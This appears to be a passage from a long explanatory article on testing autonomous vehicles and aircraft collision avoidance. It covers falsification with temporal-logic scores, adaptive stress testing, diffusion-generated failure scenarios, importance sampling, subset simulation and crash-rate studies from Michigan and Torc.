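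Further runs should remove things the fallback relies on. Waymo's facilities lost power that afternoon, so one run should close a depot. Others should take an assistance centre offline, flood the emergency hotline with calls, and cut the mobile network so that each car has to get out of the way without advice. Remote assistants should also give a few wrong answers, because staff under pressure make mistakes and the cars may not catch them. *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

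The test should also cover the operator's countermeasures. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. A load test would show whether it does this early enough, since withdrawing a car from service doesn't help much if the car is already stuck at a junction.

Simulation can't show whether a tow truck can get through the traffic or whether a firefighter can move a stopped car. San Francisco's agencies have asked the state to make operators test their emergency plans with the agencies, in tabletop exercises and, if a city requests it, on real streets. The requirements would increase with the size of the fleet. Koopman says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it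 can handle an earthquake.

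## Searching simulations for failures

In most of the tests described so far, a person chose the bad conditions, such as a blacked-out camera, a hidden police officer or a city-wide power cut. In falsification, a program searches for an input that makes a system violate a stated safety requirement. The program simulates a run, measures how close the system came to a violation, and uses the result to decide what to try next. FADE, for example, adjusted sensor faults until Apollo broke a traffic rule.

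### Scoring a run

To measure closeness, engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how quantities change over time. The requirement "always keep more than 2 metres from the cyclist" becomes

G[0, 4] (distance > 2)

where G ("globally") means that the condition holds at every moment of the interval, here from 0 to 4 seconds. The margin at each moment is the distance minus 2, and the score for the run is the smallest margin. Researchers call this score the robustness.

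| Run | Distance at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds (m) | Smallest distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 6, 4.5, 5, 8 | 4.5 | +2.5 |
| B | 9, 5, 2.3, 3, 6 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| C | 9, 4, 1.4, 2.5, 5 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

Run C violates the requirement. Runs A and B satisfy it, but their scores show that B is much closer to a violation, so a search should try variations of B before variations of A. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas) scores requirements this way in a related logic, and *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) does so for signal temporal logic.

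If a requirement says that something must happen at least once, its score is the largest margin in the interval. For example, a fallback might require the car to slow to below 1 metre per second within 10 seconds of a camera failure. If the car's lowest speed in that time is 3 metres per second, the score is 1 − 3 = −2.

If two requirements must both hold, the score is the smaller of their two scores, which can make the search less effective when the units differ. Suppose the car must keep more than 2 metres away and also stay below 50 km/h. A run with margins of 2.5 metres and 20 km/h scores 2.5. A faster run with the same distance margin but a speed margin of 4 km/h also scores 2.5, so the score doesn't reflect that the car is now close to speeding. Dividing each of the faster run's margins by a typical range, say 10 metres and 50 km/h, gives 0.25 and 0.08, and the speed then determines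 the score.

### Lowering the score

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car's speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The search sets seven throttle values and three brake values, each set spread evenly over 50 seconds. With only 11 possible settings for each value, there would be 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, combinations.

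With the first three throttle values at full and the rest at zero, the car reaches 119.6 in the first 20 seconds and scores +0.42. The fourth value applies at 25 seconds, but the simulator moves smoothly from one value to the next, so the throttle has already fallen to 60% by 20 seconds. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 and scores −0.21, a violation.

An optimiser finds inputs that cause a violation by repeated trial. A simple one changes a value slightly, reruns the simulation and keeps the change if the score falls. It also has to accept a higher score occasionally, or it can get stuck at a setting where every small change raises the score but a large one would cause a violation.

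Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a large language model. After each run, the model received the score, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the output values at the moment that determined the score. This method needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools for 14 of 21 requirements from the ARCH-COMP competition. For six requirements, it typically found a violation on the first try, since general knowledge, such as what a throttle does, is enough to guess which inputs would make a car go too fast. The benchmarks are public, so they may also have been in the model's training data. The method's advantage could be smaller for a system whose weak points aren't obvious from the names of its inputs.

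### Adaptive stress testing

A search that minimises the score will accept any violation, however improbable. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. It also chooses the conditions one step at a time during the run, which makes the search a sequential decision problem. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define its parts:

- The state is everything in the simulation at one moment, including the positions and speeds of all the vehicles and the internal memory of the system under test.
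- A disturbance is anything random that can affect the system, such as a gust of wind or another driver's next move. A model gives the probability of each disturbance in each state.
- The reward tells the search how well it is doing.

At every step before the end, the reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. A run that ends in a failure adds a fixed bonus to the total. Any other run subtracts its miss distance, the closest it came to a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the one with the highest total is the most likely.

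In the invented example below, the search chooses three moves for a cyclist.

| Run | Probabilities of the three moves | Result | Sum of logarithms | Total with no bonus | Total with a bonus of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | Collision | −3.7 | −3.7 | 96.3 |
| B | 0.001, 0.9, 0.9 | Collision | −7.1 | −7.1 | 92.9 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | Misses by 3 m | −0.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 |

Without a bonus, run C, in which nothing goes wrong, would rank first. A bonus of 100 puts both collisions above run C, and run A ranks above run B because A is about 30 times as likely.

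### Near misses between aircraft

Adaptive stress testing began in aviation, and researchers have since applied it to driving and language models. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) lists the search for failures in collision avoidance systems among its first uses. Lee and colleagues used the method to test prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing to replace the existing system, TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. The tests searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

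The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software that hid its internal state. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the simulator was also complicated, with models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, so the search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of controlling each part directly. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the search could return to any moment by restarting the simulation and replaying the seeds up to that point.

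The sequences form a tree that branches wherever the search has tried more than one seed. At each branch, the search picks the seed with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *Q* is the average total reward after that seed, *n* is how often the search has tried the seed, *N* is how often it has reached the branch, and *c* sets how strongly it favours rarely tried seeds. Lee and colleagues used *c* = 100. Suppose one seed averages −40 over 50 tries and another averages −60 over 4 tries. Their values are −12 and +40, so the search tries the second again, because four tries are too few to rule it out.

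Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near collisions in 18 of them. Random simulation found none in the same amount of computer time. In one of the 18 encounters, the system told a pilot to climb, but the simulated pilots took five seconds to react to a first instruction. The aircraft dropped below the other one during that delay, and then climbed back towards it.

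With three aircraft, 1,000 runs for each of 100 encounters produced 25 near collisions, some of them caused by contradictory information. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, with messages that determine which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they fly around it. In these failures, all three received conflicting messages and therefore the same instruction, so none moved out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. The search found it independently, which is good evidence that the method can detect real design flaws.

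### Generating failures with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates new examples by removing noise. Engineers train it by adding random noise to existing examples in many small steps and teaching it to reverse each step. It can then turn pure noise into a new example, such as the paths of ten vehicles through a junction. Ordinary examples rarely contain a failure, so the search has to steer the model towards dangerous ones.

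Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, analyse one way to steer the search towards dangerous scenarios. They multiply the probability of each scenario by *e*^(*βS*), where *S* is a score that is higher for more dangerous scenarios and *β* sets how strongly the search favours them, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose 99% of scenarios are ordinary (*S* = 0), 0.9% are near misses (*S* = 1) and 0.1% are collisions (*S* = 2). With *β* = 3, the share of collisions rises to 26%, and with *β* = 5 it rises to 90%. Of all the ways to raise the average score by a given amount, this method changes the original distribution the least, by a standard measure of how much distributions differ. It is a form of importance sampling, which engineers also use to estimate how rare failures are.

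The method works only if failures tend to score higher than harmless runs. A score based on distance alone would favour traffic jams, where cars are close together but hardly moving.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate sensor errors. A simulated car crosses a four-way junction while one other vehicle approaches. The car measures the other vehicle's position and speed 23 times, with random errors, and adjusts its own acceleration but not its path. Each example is a full sequence of errors, made up of 92 numbers. In each round of training, the model generates 256 sequences and the simulator runs them. The model then trains on the sequences that brought the vehicles closest together, with the cut-off set at the closest tenth of the latest batch.

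Wang and colleagues also ran random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks to find out what the real failures look like. Their baseline was the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a bell-shaped distribution to the most dangerous errors found so far. The last two columns show how many of each method's runs ended in a collision.

| Other vehicle comes from | Collisions in random runs | Random rate | Diffusion model | Cross-entropy method |
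|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1,028 in 707.2 million | 1 in 688,000 | 21.3% | 0% |
| West | 1,083 in 50 million | 1 in 46,000 | 0.94% | 0.69% |
| East | 1,017 in 11 million | 1 in 10,800 | 1.60% | 1.38% |
| North | 1,892 in 2.5 million | 1 in 1,320 | 0.48% | 1.30% |

The trained model did much better in the south scenario than in the north. In the south, training took about five rounds, or roughly 1,300 simulated runs, and the model then produced a collision in about one run in five. In the north, training took 30 rounds and 90 hours, and the model was only about six times as efficient as random simulation and worse than the baseline. These collision rates measure how well the generator finds collisions, not how often the car crashes. In random simulation of the south scenario, the car crashes once in 688,000 runs. That rate doesn't apply to real cars either, because Wang and colleagues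 chose a level of sensor noise that would cause enough collisions to study.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, tested three driving planners by generating dangerous traffic instead of sensor errors. Their method, E², first simulates ordinary traffic and identifies the vehicles whose paths bring them close to others. A small language model rejects unsuitable ones, such as parked cars. A diffusion model then steers the chosen vehicles towards a collision with the car under test while keeping the rest of the traffic close to normal.

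On scenes from nuScenes, E² caused collisions in 60.3% of runs, compared with 51.3% for STRIVE, the most successful of five earlier methods. On scenes from nuPlan, another driving dataset, it caused collisions in 78.6%, compared with 57.1% for the only baseline tested there.

Guo and colleagues give averages over seven random seeds but no total number of runs, so their search is hard to compare with other studies on the number of runs needed. Some of the results may rest on few runs, because the three planners' collision rates of 51.43%, 51.43% and 25.71% match 18/35, 18/35 and 9/35. If there were only 35 runs per planner, a true rate of 51% could easily produce a measured rate from 35% to 68%.

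They also retrained one planner on the generated scenarios. On scenes not used in the retraining, its failure rate fell by 30% to 37.5%.

### Crashes that wouldn't happen

The easiest way to make a car crash is to have another vehicle ram it, so a search with no limits will quickly find crashes that reveal little about the car. Most methods therefore penalise unlikely behaviour. Adaptive stress testing does this through the logarithms in the reward, and E² penalises departures from the traffic patterns the diffusion model has learned. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that steers several ships towards one with a collision avoidance system, using a reward that discourages abrupt changes of course.

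The penalty greatly affects how many failures a search finds. When Guo and colleagues steered vehicles only towards collisions, 87.9% of runs ended in one. Adding the terms that keep traffic physically possible and within the rules cut this to 51.4%, and the share of runs in which a vehicle left the road fell from 1.44% to 0.10%. Crash counts are therefore a poor way to compare searches unless their scenarios are similarly realistic.

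Realism is harder to measure. In the same comparison, the realism score rose only from 0.729 to 0.746. That score compares the overall statistics of simulated and real movement, so it may hardly change when one vehicle among many moves unrealistically.

A likelihood penalty also depends on the accuracy of the model used to estimate likelihood. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in which one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another. These events already had a very low probability in their model, which was learned from radar data. The researchers judged them to be even rarer in practice, because real pilots receive a warning about nearby traffic before the first instruction, and the simulator didn't include that warning.

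A strong penalty on unlikely scenarios can hide real failures, which a tester might consider worse than inventing false ones. A model trained on ordinary freeway traffic would give almost no probability to a patrol car weaving across every lane, so a search with a strong penalty would avoid the police traffic break that Waymo's car mishandled. Testers can guard against this by running the search both with and without the penalty, and having people who know the roads review the failures found only without it. Even in a realistic scenario, a flaw in the simulator can cause a crash that would not happen on a real road.

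### Many copies of one failure

Once a search finds a weakness, the quickest way to find more failures is to make small changes to the same scenario. Suppose one search finds 500 collisions, of which 490 involve a cyclist hidden by a van and 10 involve a misread traffic light. Another finds 60 collisions, spread evenly over 12 types. A simple measure of diversity squares each type's share, adds the squares and divides 1 by the total. This gives 1.04 for the first search and 12 for the second, whose results are far more useful to an engineer.

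Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, build diversity into the search. They group the scenarios already tested into clusters and look for new ones that lie far from every cluster or on the border between two. From these candidates they keep the ones likely to fail, sort them into groups and test one from the middle of each group. On tasks that included driving and a four-legged robot, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods, including some severe failures that the others missed.

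Wang and colleagues could check diversity more directly because they had a large sample of real failures from their random simulations. They measured coverage, roughly the share of those failures that resembled at least one generated failure. The diffusion model covered 80% in the south scenario and 90% in the north, but only 43% in the west. In the north, the cross-entropy method caused more collisions than the diffusion model but covered only 48%, so its higher collision rate came from repeating a narrower range of failures. This check is rarely possible, since anyone able to run 700 million random simulations would have less need for a search.

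Any diversity measure depends on what counts as different. Comparing locations would count one planning error at ten junctions as ten failures, while comparing the shape of the crash would count two unrelated errors as one if both cause a side impact. To check which failures share a cause, engineers can rerun every failure the search found after they fix an error. The failures that disappear were probably caused by that error.

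### Crashes nobody could avoid

A search designed to reduce the distance to a pedestrian will generate scenarios in which the pedestrian steps out directly in front of the car. Toyota Research Institute of North America points out in a presentation that "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement, because it needs an "unless". The oracle described earlier, based on the lowest achievable impact speed, accounts for unavoidable crashes after the run, but keeping the search away from them is more efficient.

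*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CCTest, which uses limits on braking and acceleration to calculate the hardest situation a car could still handle, then tests the car in that situation. The car from the earlier braking examples, for instance, needs 18.6 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. A pedestrian who steps out 19 metres ahead is therefore a hard but fair test, whereas braking can't prevent a collision if the pedestrian is only 10 metres ahead.

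This calculation can wrongly classify a collision as unavoidable if it starts when the pedestrian appears. Suppose the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead. The car can't stop in time from 15 metres per second, but it can from 10. A careful driver would have slowed down before reaching the van. The calculation should therefore start early enough to include the choice of speed.

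Another check is to give the same situation to a different system. Lee and colleagues did this in an extension called differential stress testing, which runs two simulators side by side and rewards the search when one system fails and the other doesn't. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 near collisions that occurred when aircraft used ACAS X but not when they used TCAS. These came from only 10 of the encounters, so many were variations of each other. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 near collisions, from 22 encounters, that occurred with TCAS but not with ACAS X.

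In several of the ACAS X failures, TCAS had warned the pilots earlier. ACAS X alerts later to cut unnecessary alarms, which suggests that earlier alerts could have prevented these failures but would have caused more of those alarms. The comparison is imperfect evidence, because once the two systems give different instructions, the simulated aircraft are in different states and the same seed can produce different movements. The system that avoided the collision may have had an easier encounter.

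### What engineers at a carmaker thought

For their May 2026 review, Song and colleagues also asked whether such methods would help a company that builds these systems. Four practitioners at a long-established carmaker proposed 12 questions about testing, and five rated them from 1 to 5. Two questions tied for the highest average rating, 4.4: how testing should change for end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving, and how to argue that the testing of such a system is complete. The credibility of simulation was next, at 4.2.

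The researchers then searched for papers on the top two questions and selected 17 of 1,389. Sixteen were about generating critical scenarios, and only one was about completeness. Academic work therefore concentrates on finding failures, while the engineers also wanted to know when they had searched enough. They still had no agreed way to set a coverage target or to determine what reaching it would prove about safety.

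Song and colleagues presented the papers to 21 practitioners, who found most of the methods relevant but had reservations:

- **Realism.** They doubted scenarios from searches that aimed only to break a rule, such as a speed limit, and wanted extra constraints to keep them plausible. They also questioned whether tiny changes to individual pixels correspond to anything a real camera would record. A study of adversarial patterns on a pedestrian's clothing seemed more relevant, because they had seen clothing colours make perception software miss people.
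- **Number of parameters.** Even simple scenes need many parameters, and the papers often left it unclear which ones the search had varied. The company already used subset simulation, a way to estimate rare failure rates, and had met the same problem there.
- **Tools.** Many of the company's scenarios were recordings that engineers couldn't freely change, so a search had nothing to adjust. Methods that chained several models together would take a lot of work to integrate.

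They rated CCTest highly because differences between systems show up most clearly near the limit of what a car can handle. They gave low priority to a method that searches for deadlocks, in which several driverless cars block each other, because they considered collisions more serious. That is a reasonable choice for a carmaker with few driverless cars on the road, but probably not for a robotaxi operator, given what happened in San Francisco.

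These are one company's opinions, based on its staff seeing the methods presented rather than trying them. Still, they suggest that a search that needs a fully adjustable simulator may be of little use to a company that mainly has recordings.

### When a search finds nothing

Sitorus and colleagues describe a convention in which engineers consider a system safe if a limited search finds no failure, or if its estimated probability of failure is low enough. Failing to find a failure is weak evidence of safety. In the south scenario at the junction, the cross-entropy method ran for about 32 hours and its final samples contained no collisions. Without the 707 million random runs, an engineer might have concluded that collisions could not happen in that scenario.

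One possible reason is that the cross-entropy method models failures as a single bell-shaped cluster, while the failures in the south scenario were widely scattered. In the aircraft tests, the search found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether none was possible or the search missed one.

The score may also stay the same as the search gets closer to a failure. Suppose a car keeps 3 metres from pedestrians except under one narrow combination of clothing colour and low sun, which makes up one ten-thousandth of the search space. The margin is +1 everywhere else, so it can't guide the optimiser towards the failure, and a search of 1,000 runs would find the failure by luck only about 10% of the time.

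A search also can't find failures that depend on something it doesn't vary. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, and their aircraft had noise-free sensors, so no search in that simulator could show what ACAS X does with a faulty altitude reading.

When a search finds no failures, engineers can test the search by planting known errors in a copy of the software and running the same search on that copy. If it misses 6 of 20 planted errors, its failure to find real ones is weak evidence that there are none. If it finds all 20, the evidence is stronger, but only for errors similar to the ones the engineers thought to plant.

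## Estimating how likely a rare failure is

A search can show how a car fails but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. Engineers need that rate to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Random simulation estimates it directly but takes an enormous number of runs. Faster methods exist, but they can be badly wrong without any visible sign.

### Counting failures in random runs

In plain random simulation, or Monte Carlo simulation, the tester draws the conditions for each run from the operational profile, simulates *n* runs and divides the number of failures by *n*. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the number of failures has a mean of *pn* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)*n*. The estimate therefore has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and dividing by *p* gives the relative error:

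√((1 − *p*) / (*pn*))

Estimating a failure probability *p* with a relative error of 10% requires *n* = (1 − *p*)/(0.01*p*) runs, or about 100 million for a one-in-a-million failure. At two minutes a run, that would take one computer 380 years. Even then, the estimate would be within 10% of the true value only about two thirds of the time.

Because *pn* is the expected number of failures, the relative error for a rare failure is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. A hundred failures give an error of 10%, 25 give 20% and four give 50%, however many runs it took to find them. The 1,028 collisions in the random runs of the south junction scenario described earlier give an error of about 3%.

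### Weighting dangerous runs

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. Suppose a van hides a cyclist in one right turn out of 1,000, and the car hits one in 100 of the hidden cyclists. The collision rate is one in 100,000 turns, so 10,000 random runs would probably contain no collision.

The tester instead puts a hidden cyclist in half of the 10,000 runs, which produces about 50 collisions. Each one counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a collision, because hidden cyclists are 500 times as common in the test as on the road. The estimated collision rate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 100,000 runs, which matches the true rate.

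A collision in one of the other 5,000 runs would count as 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, about a thousand times as much. One such collision would raise the estimate about twentyfold, so an estimate that has looked stable for thousands of runs can jump.

In general, let *P*(*x*) be the real probability of conditions *x*, let *q*(*x*) be their probability in the test, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then

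*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

The tester draws runs from *q*, the proposal, and gives each failure a weight equal to the likelihood ratio *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The average weight over all the runs, counting runs without a failure as zero, is an estimate of *p*.

The saving can be huge. Suppose a car's error in measuring the distance to the vehicle ahead follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the car brakes too late and collides if the error exceeds 5. The probability of that is 0.29 in a million, so plain simulation would need about 350 million runs for a relative error of 10%. If the tester draws errors from a normal distribution centred on 5 instead of 0, about half the runs end in a collision, and the weight works out as

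*e*^(12.5 − 5*x*)

An error of 5.2 counts as 1.4 millionths of a collision and an error of 5.9 as 0.04 millionths. An error of 4.6 causes no collision, so it counts as zero. With this proposal, about 570 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%.

The best possible proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every weight would then equal *p*, and one run would give the exact answer. Khandait and colleagues point out that drawing from this distribution requires already knowing which conditions cause failures. They also explain why making only one condition common may not be enough. If a failure requires a rare input and a rare response to it, each with a probability of one in 1,000, a tester who makes only the input common still needs about 1,000 runs for each failure.

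### A precise answer that is 13 times too low

Suppose the same car also brakes hard for no reason whenever the distance error falls below −4.5, and another vehicle hits it from behind. This happens in 3.4 in a million runs, so the true collision rate is 3.7 in a million. A tester who knows only about late braking still centres the proposal on 5, so the chance that any one run has an error below −4.5 is about one in 10²¹.

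After 1,000 runs, the tester reports a collision rate of 0.29 in a million with a relative error of 7.5%, but the true rate is 13 times higher. The results don't show this mistake because the tester calculates the relative error from the same runs that missed the needless braking. Running ten times as many simulations would lower the reported error, but the estimate would still be wrong.

In theory the method is still unbiased here, so its estimates would average to the right answer over endlessly repeated tests. But that average depends on a collision that has a weight of about 10¹⁵ and that no tester will ever observe.

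One safeguard is a defensive mixture, in which some runs come from the dangerous distribution and the rest from the ordinary one. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a share *α* of the runs comes from the dangerous distribution, no run's weight can exceed 1/(1 − *α*), which is 2 for an even split.

The mixture alone wouldn't fix the problem in the braking example, since 500 ordinary runs have less than a 0.2% chance of including a collision from behind. But limiting the weights lets the tester calculate an upper bound on the failure rate that is valid however poor the proposal is. With an even split and 95% confidence, Dietrich and colleagues' formula can't give a bound below 1.7% after 1,000 runs, and a bound of one in a million would take at least 17 million runs.

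The failures in the paper's own experiments were much more common. The experiments simulated a drone that had to stay within a range of heights, with 15% of the draws taken from a region where a model predicted failures. Some failures fell outside that region. A million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% for plain simulation and a true rate of about 1.37%. The bound was valid despite the imperfect model, but it was only slightly tighter than the bound from plain simulation.

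### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which needs no proposal distribution, splits a very small probability into a product of several larger ones that are each easy to estimate. For example, six steps with a probability of 0.1 each give 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

The tester starts with 1,000 random runs, scores each by how close it came to a failure, and keeps the worst 100. The score that separates them from the rest becomes the first cut-off. To get back to 1,000 runs, the tester makes small random changes to the conditions in the surviving runs. The tester accepts or rejects each change using a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo, so that the new conditions keep their real relative frequencies. If a changed run falls short of the cut-off, the tester discards it and counts the old run again. The worst 100 of the new 1,000 set the next cut-off, and the tester repeats the process.

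If the score is the distance error from the earlier example and a collision now requires an error above 4.75, the cut-offs come out close to these values:

| Level | Cut-off | Share of ordinary runs beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 1 in a million |

This takes about 6,000 runs. By the Monte Carlo formula, each level has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. When independent estimates are multiplied, their squared relative errors roughly add, so the total for six levels is 0.054 and the relative error is √0.054, or 23%. Plain simulation would need about 18.5 million runs to reach the same relative error.

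The runs after the first level are not independent, though, because many are generated from the same surviving run. If this dependence triples the squared error in each of the last five levels, the relative error rises to 38%.

The number of runs needed grows slowly as failures become rarer. Estimating a one-in-a-billion failure rate takes nine levels instead of six, or about 9,000 runs. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar comparison for a failure rate of one in 100,000, with about 100,000 runs for subset simulation and 10 million for plain simulation.

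Subset simulation depends on a score that falls steadily as runs get closer to failure. If the worst 100 of the first 1,000 runs all involve heavy traffic, a failure that happens only on an empty road is lost for good at level 1. *SCARCE* replaces the hand-written score with one based on what a neural network has learned about failing and normal examples. In a test on images of handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of ordinary subset simulation. But the researchers chose their scoring rule by comparing candidates with the known failure rate, which someone testing a driverless car wouldn't have.

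Even with a good score, the method can miss a failure region because its chains of small changes can get trapped in one part of the space (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026, *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*). In the braking example, a chain with errors around +4 can't reach −4 in small steps, because the cut-off excludes everything in between. If no survivor at some level has a large negative error, the later levels will contain only late braking. Kanjilal and Bect's version chooses each level so that it keeps samples in several directions.

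### The Michigan study of 2023

In a real traffic simulation, the conditions include every choice by every driver, which makes importance sampling much harder. The weight for a run is the product of the ratios at each moment, and products of many numbers vary enormously. Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. After three moments, the variance of the weight is about 1. After 130 moments, which is 13 seconds of driving at ten moments per second, the variance is about 4 trillion, and the estimate is useless.

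*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) avoided this by rarely interfering with the simulated traffic, which followed a model of human driving built from recordings of real traffic. At critical moments, a neural network set the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle would attempt a risky manoeuvre, such as cutting in. All the other vehicles drove normally, so most of the ratios were exactly 1.

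Training this network was difficult because almost nothing dangerous happens in ordinary traffic. The researchers therefore used dense reinforcement learning, which removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins up the critical ones. On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, it removed 99.78% of the time steps.

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30% either way with 90% confidence.

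| Setting | Plain random tests | Tests with trained traffic | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The evidence is strongest for the first row, because the researchers checked it against 234 million plain simulations of that highway. The weighted crash rates agreed with the plain ones for each type of crash. The large ratios in the last two rows compare the track tests with a calculated number of plain tests, because nobody could have driven a real car among virtual vehicles 25 million times. Michigan Engineering's announcement, *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, claims 99.99% fewer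 miles, which is a factor of 10,000, but its headline gives a factor of 1,000.

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic raised the crash rate from 0.16 in a million to 3.2 in a thousand, so each crash counted on average as about 1/20,000 of a crash. At the higher rate, the 91,000 tests would have contained about 290 crashes. With equal weights, 290 crashes would give a relative error of 6%, but the researchers' precision target corresponds to 18%. The crashes therefore gave only about a tenth of the information they would have given with equal weights.

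In one variant tested in the study, the network learned from the traffic it was controlling. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like success, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. The researchers fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate driving policy that never changed.

The estimates also depend on the model of human driving, because its probabilities are the *P*(*x*) in every weight. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model predicts, every crash that starts with a cut-in should count double. Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their method agrees on average with plain simulation using the same model, so the check with 234 million runs could not reveal an error in the model. The simulations also varied only the road layout and the movement of vehicles, since including weather would have required more data.

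### A truck that didn't crash in 2,000 random runs

Researchers have mostly run methods like these on simple research planners. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) tests two of them on a commercial planner from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics. In the main scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, while random noise shifts that vehicle's perceived position. The standard deviation of the noise grows with distance. Along the road, it is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres at 50 metres.

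Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs over 26 hours. A basic driver model often used in research crashed in 40.1% of runs. The researchers then trained two search methods on the commercial planner and ran each 300 times.

| Method | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision | Average log-probability of the noise in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
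| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions, but with noise that hardly ever occurs. Its typical failure was less likely than the diffusion model's by a factor with about 600 digits, since the two log-probabilities differ by about 1,380. Such failures add practically nothing to the real failure rate. The diffusion model's noise was about as likely as ordinary random noise. It caused nine collisions, and the researchers judged that the truck could have braked in time in five of them. Those five are probably the most useful finding for the engineers.

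Despite the words "importance sampling" in its title, the study gives no failure probability. To get one, the researchers would have to divide the real probability of the noise in each collision by its probability under the diffusion model, and calculating the latter is much harder than drawing a sample from the model. With nine collisions, the estimate would also have a relative error of at least 33%. From the 2,000 random runs, the researchers can conclude only that the failure rate is unlikely to be above about one in 700.

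Any probability would also depend on the noise model. Warner and colleagues assume that sensor errors follow a simple bell curve instead of measuring real sensors, and they treat this curve as an upper limit. They argue that if a real sensor's errors are no larger, the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation. This holds for the size of each error but not for how long errors last. The model draws a new error at every time step, so ten errors in a row of at least one standard deviation to the left have a probability of about one in 100 million. A misaligned camera would produce such runs all the time. The model therefore almost rules out a leftward bias, which the researchers found was needed to cause a collision in the cut-in scenario.

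### Autoware at Mcity

In October 2026 the Michigan group published a full crash-rate estimate for Autoware, open-source driving software, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the university's test track, with six sets of traffic lights and three roundabouts. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan (3.00 per million miles).

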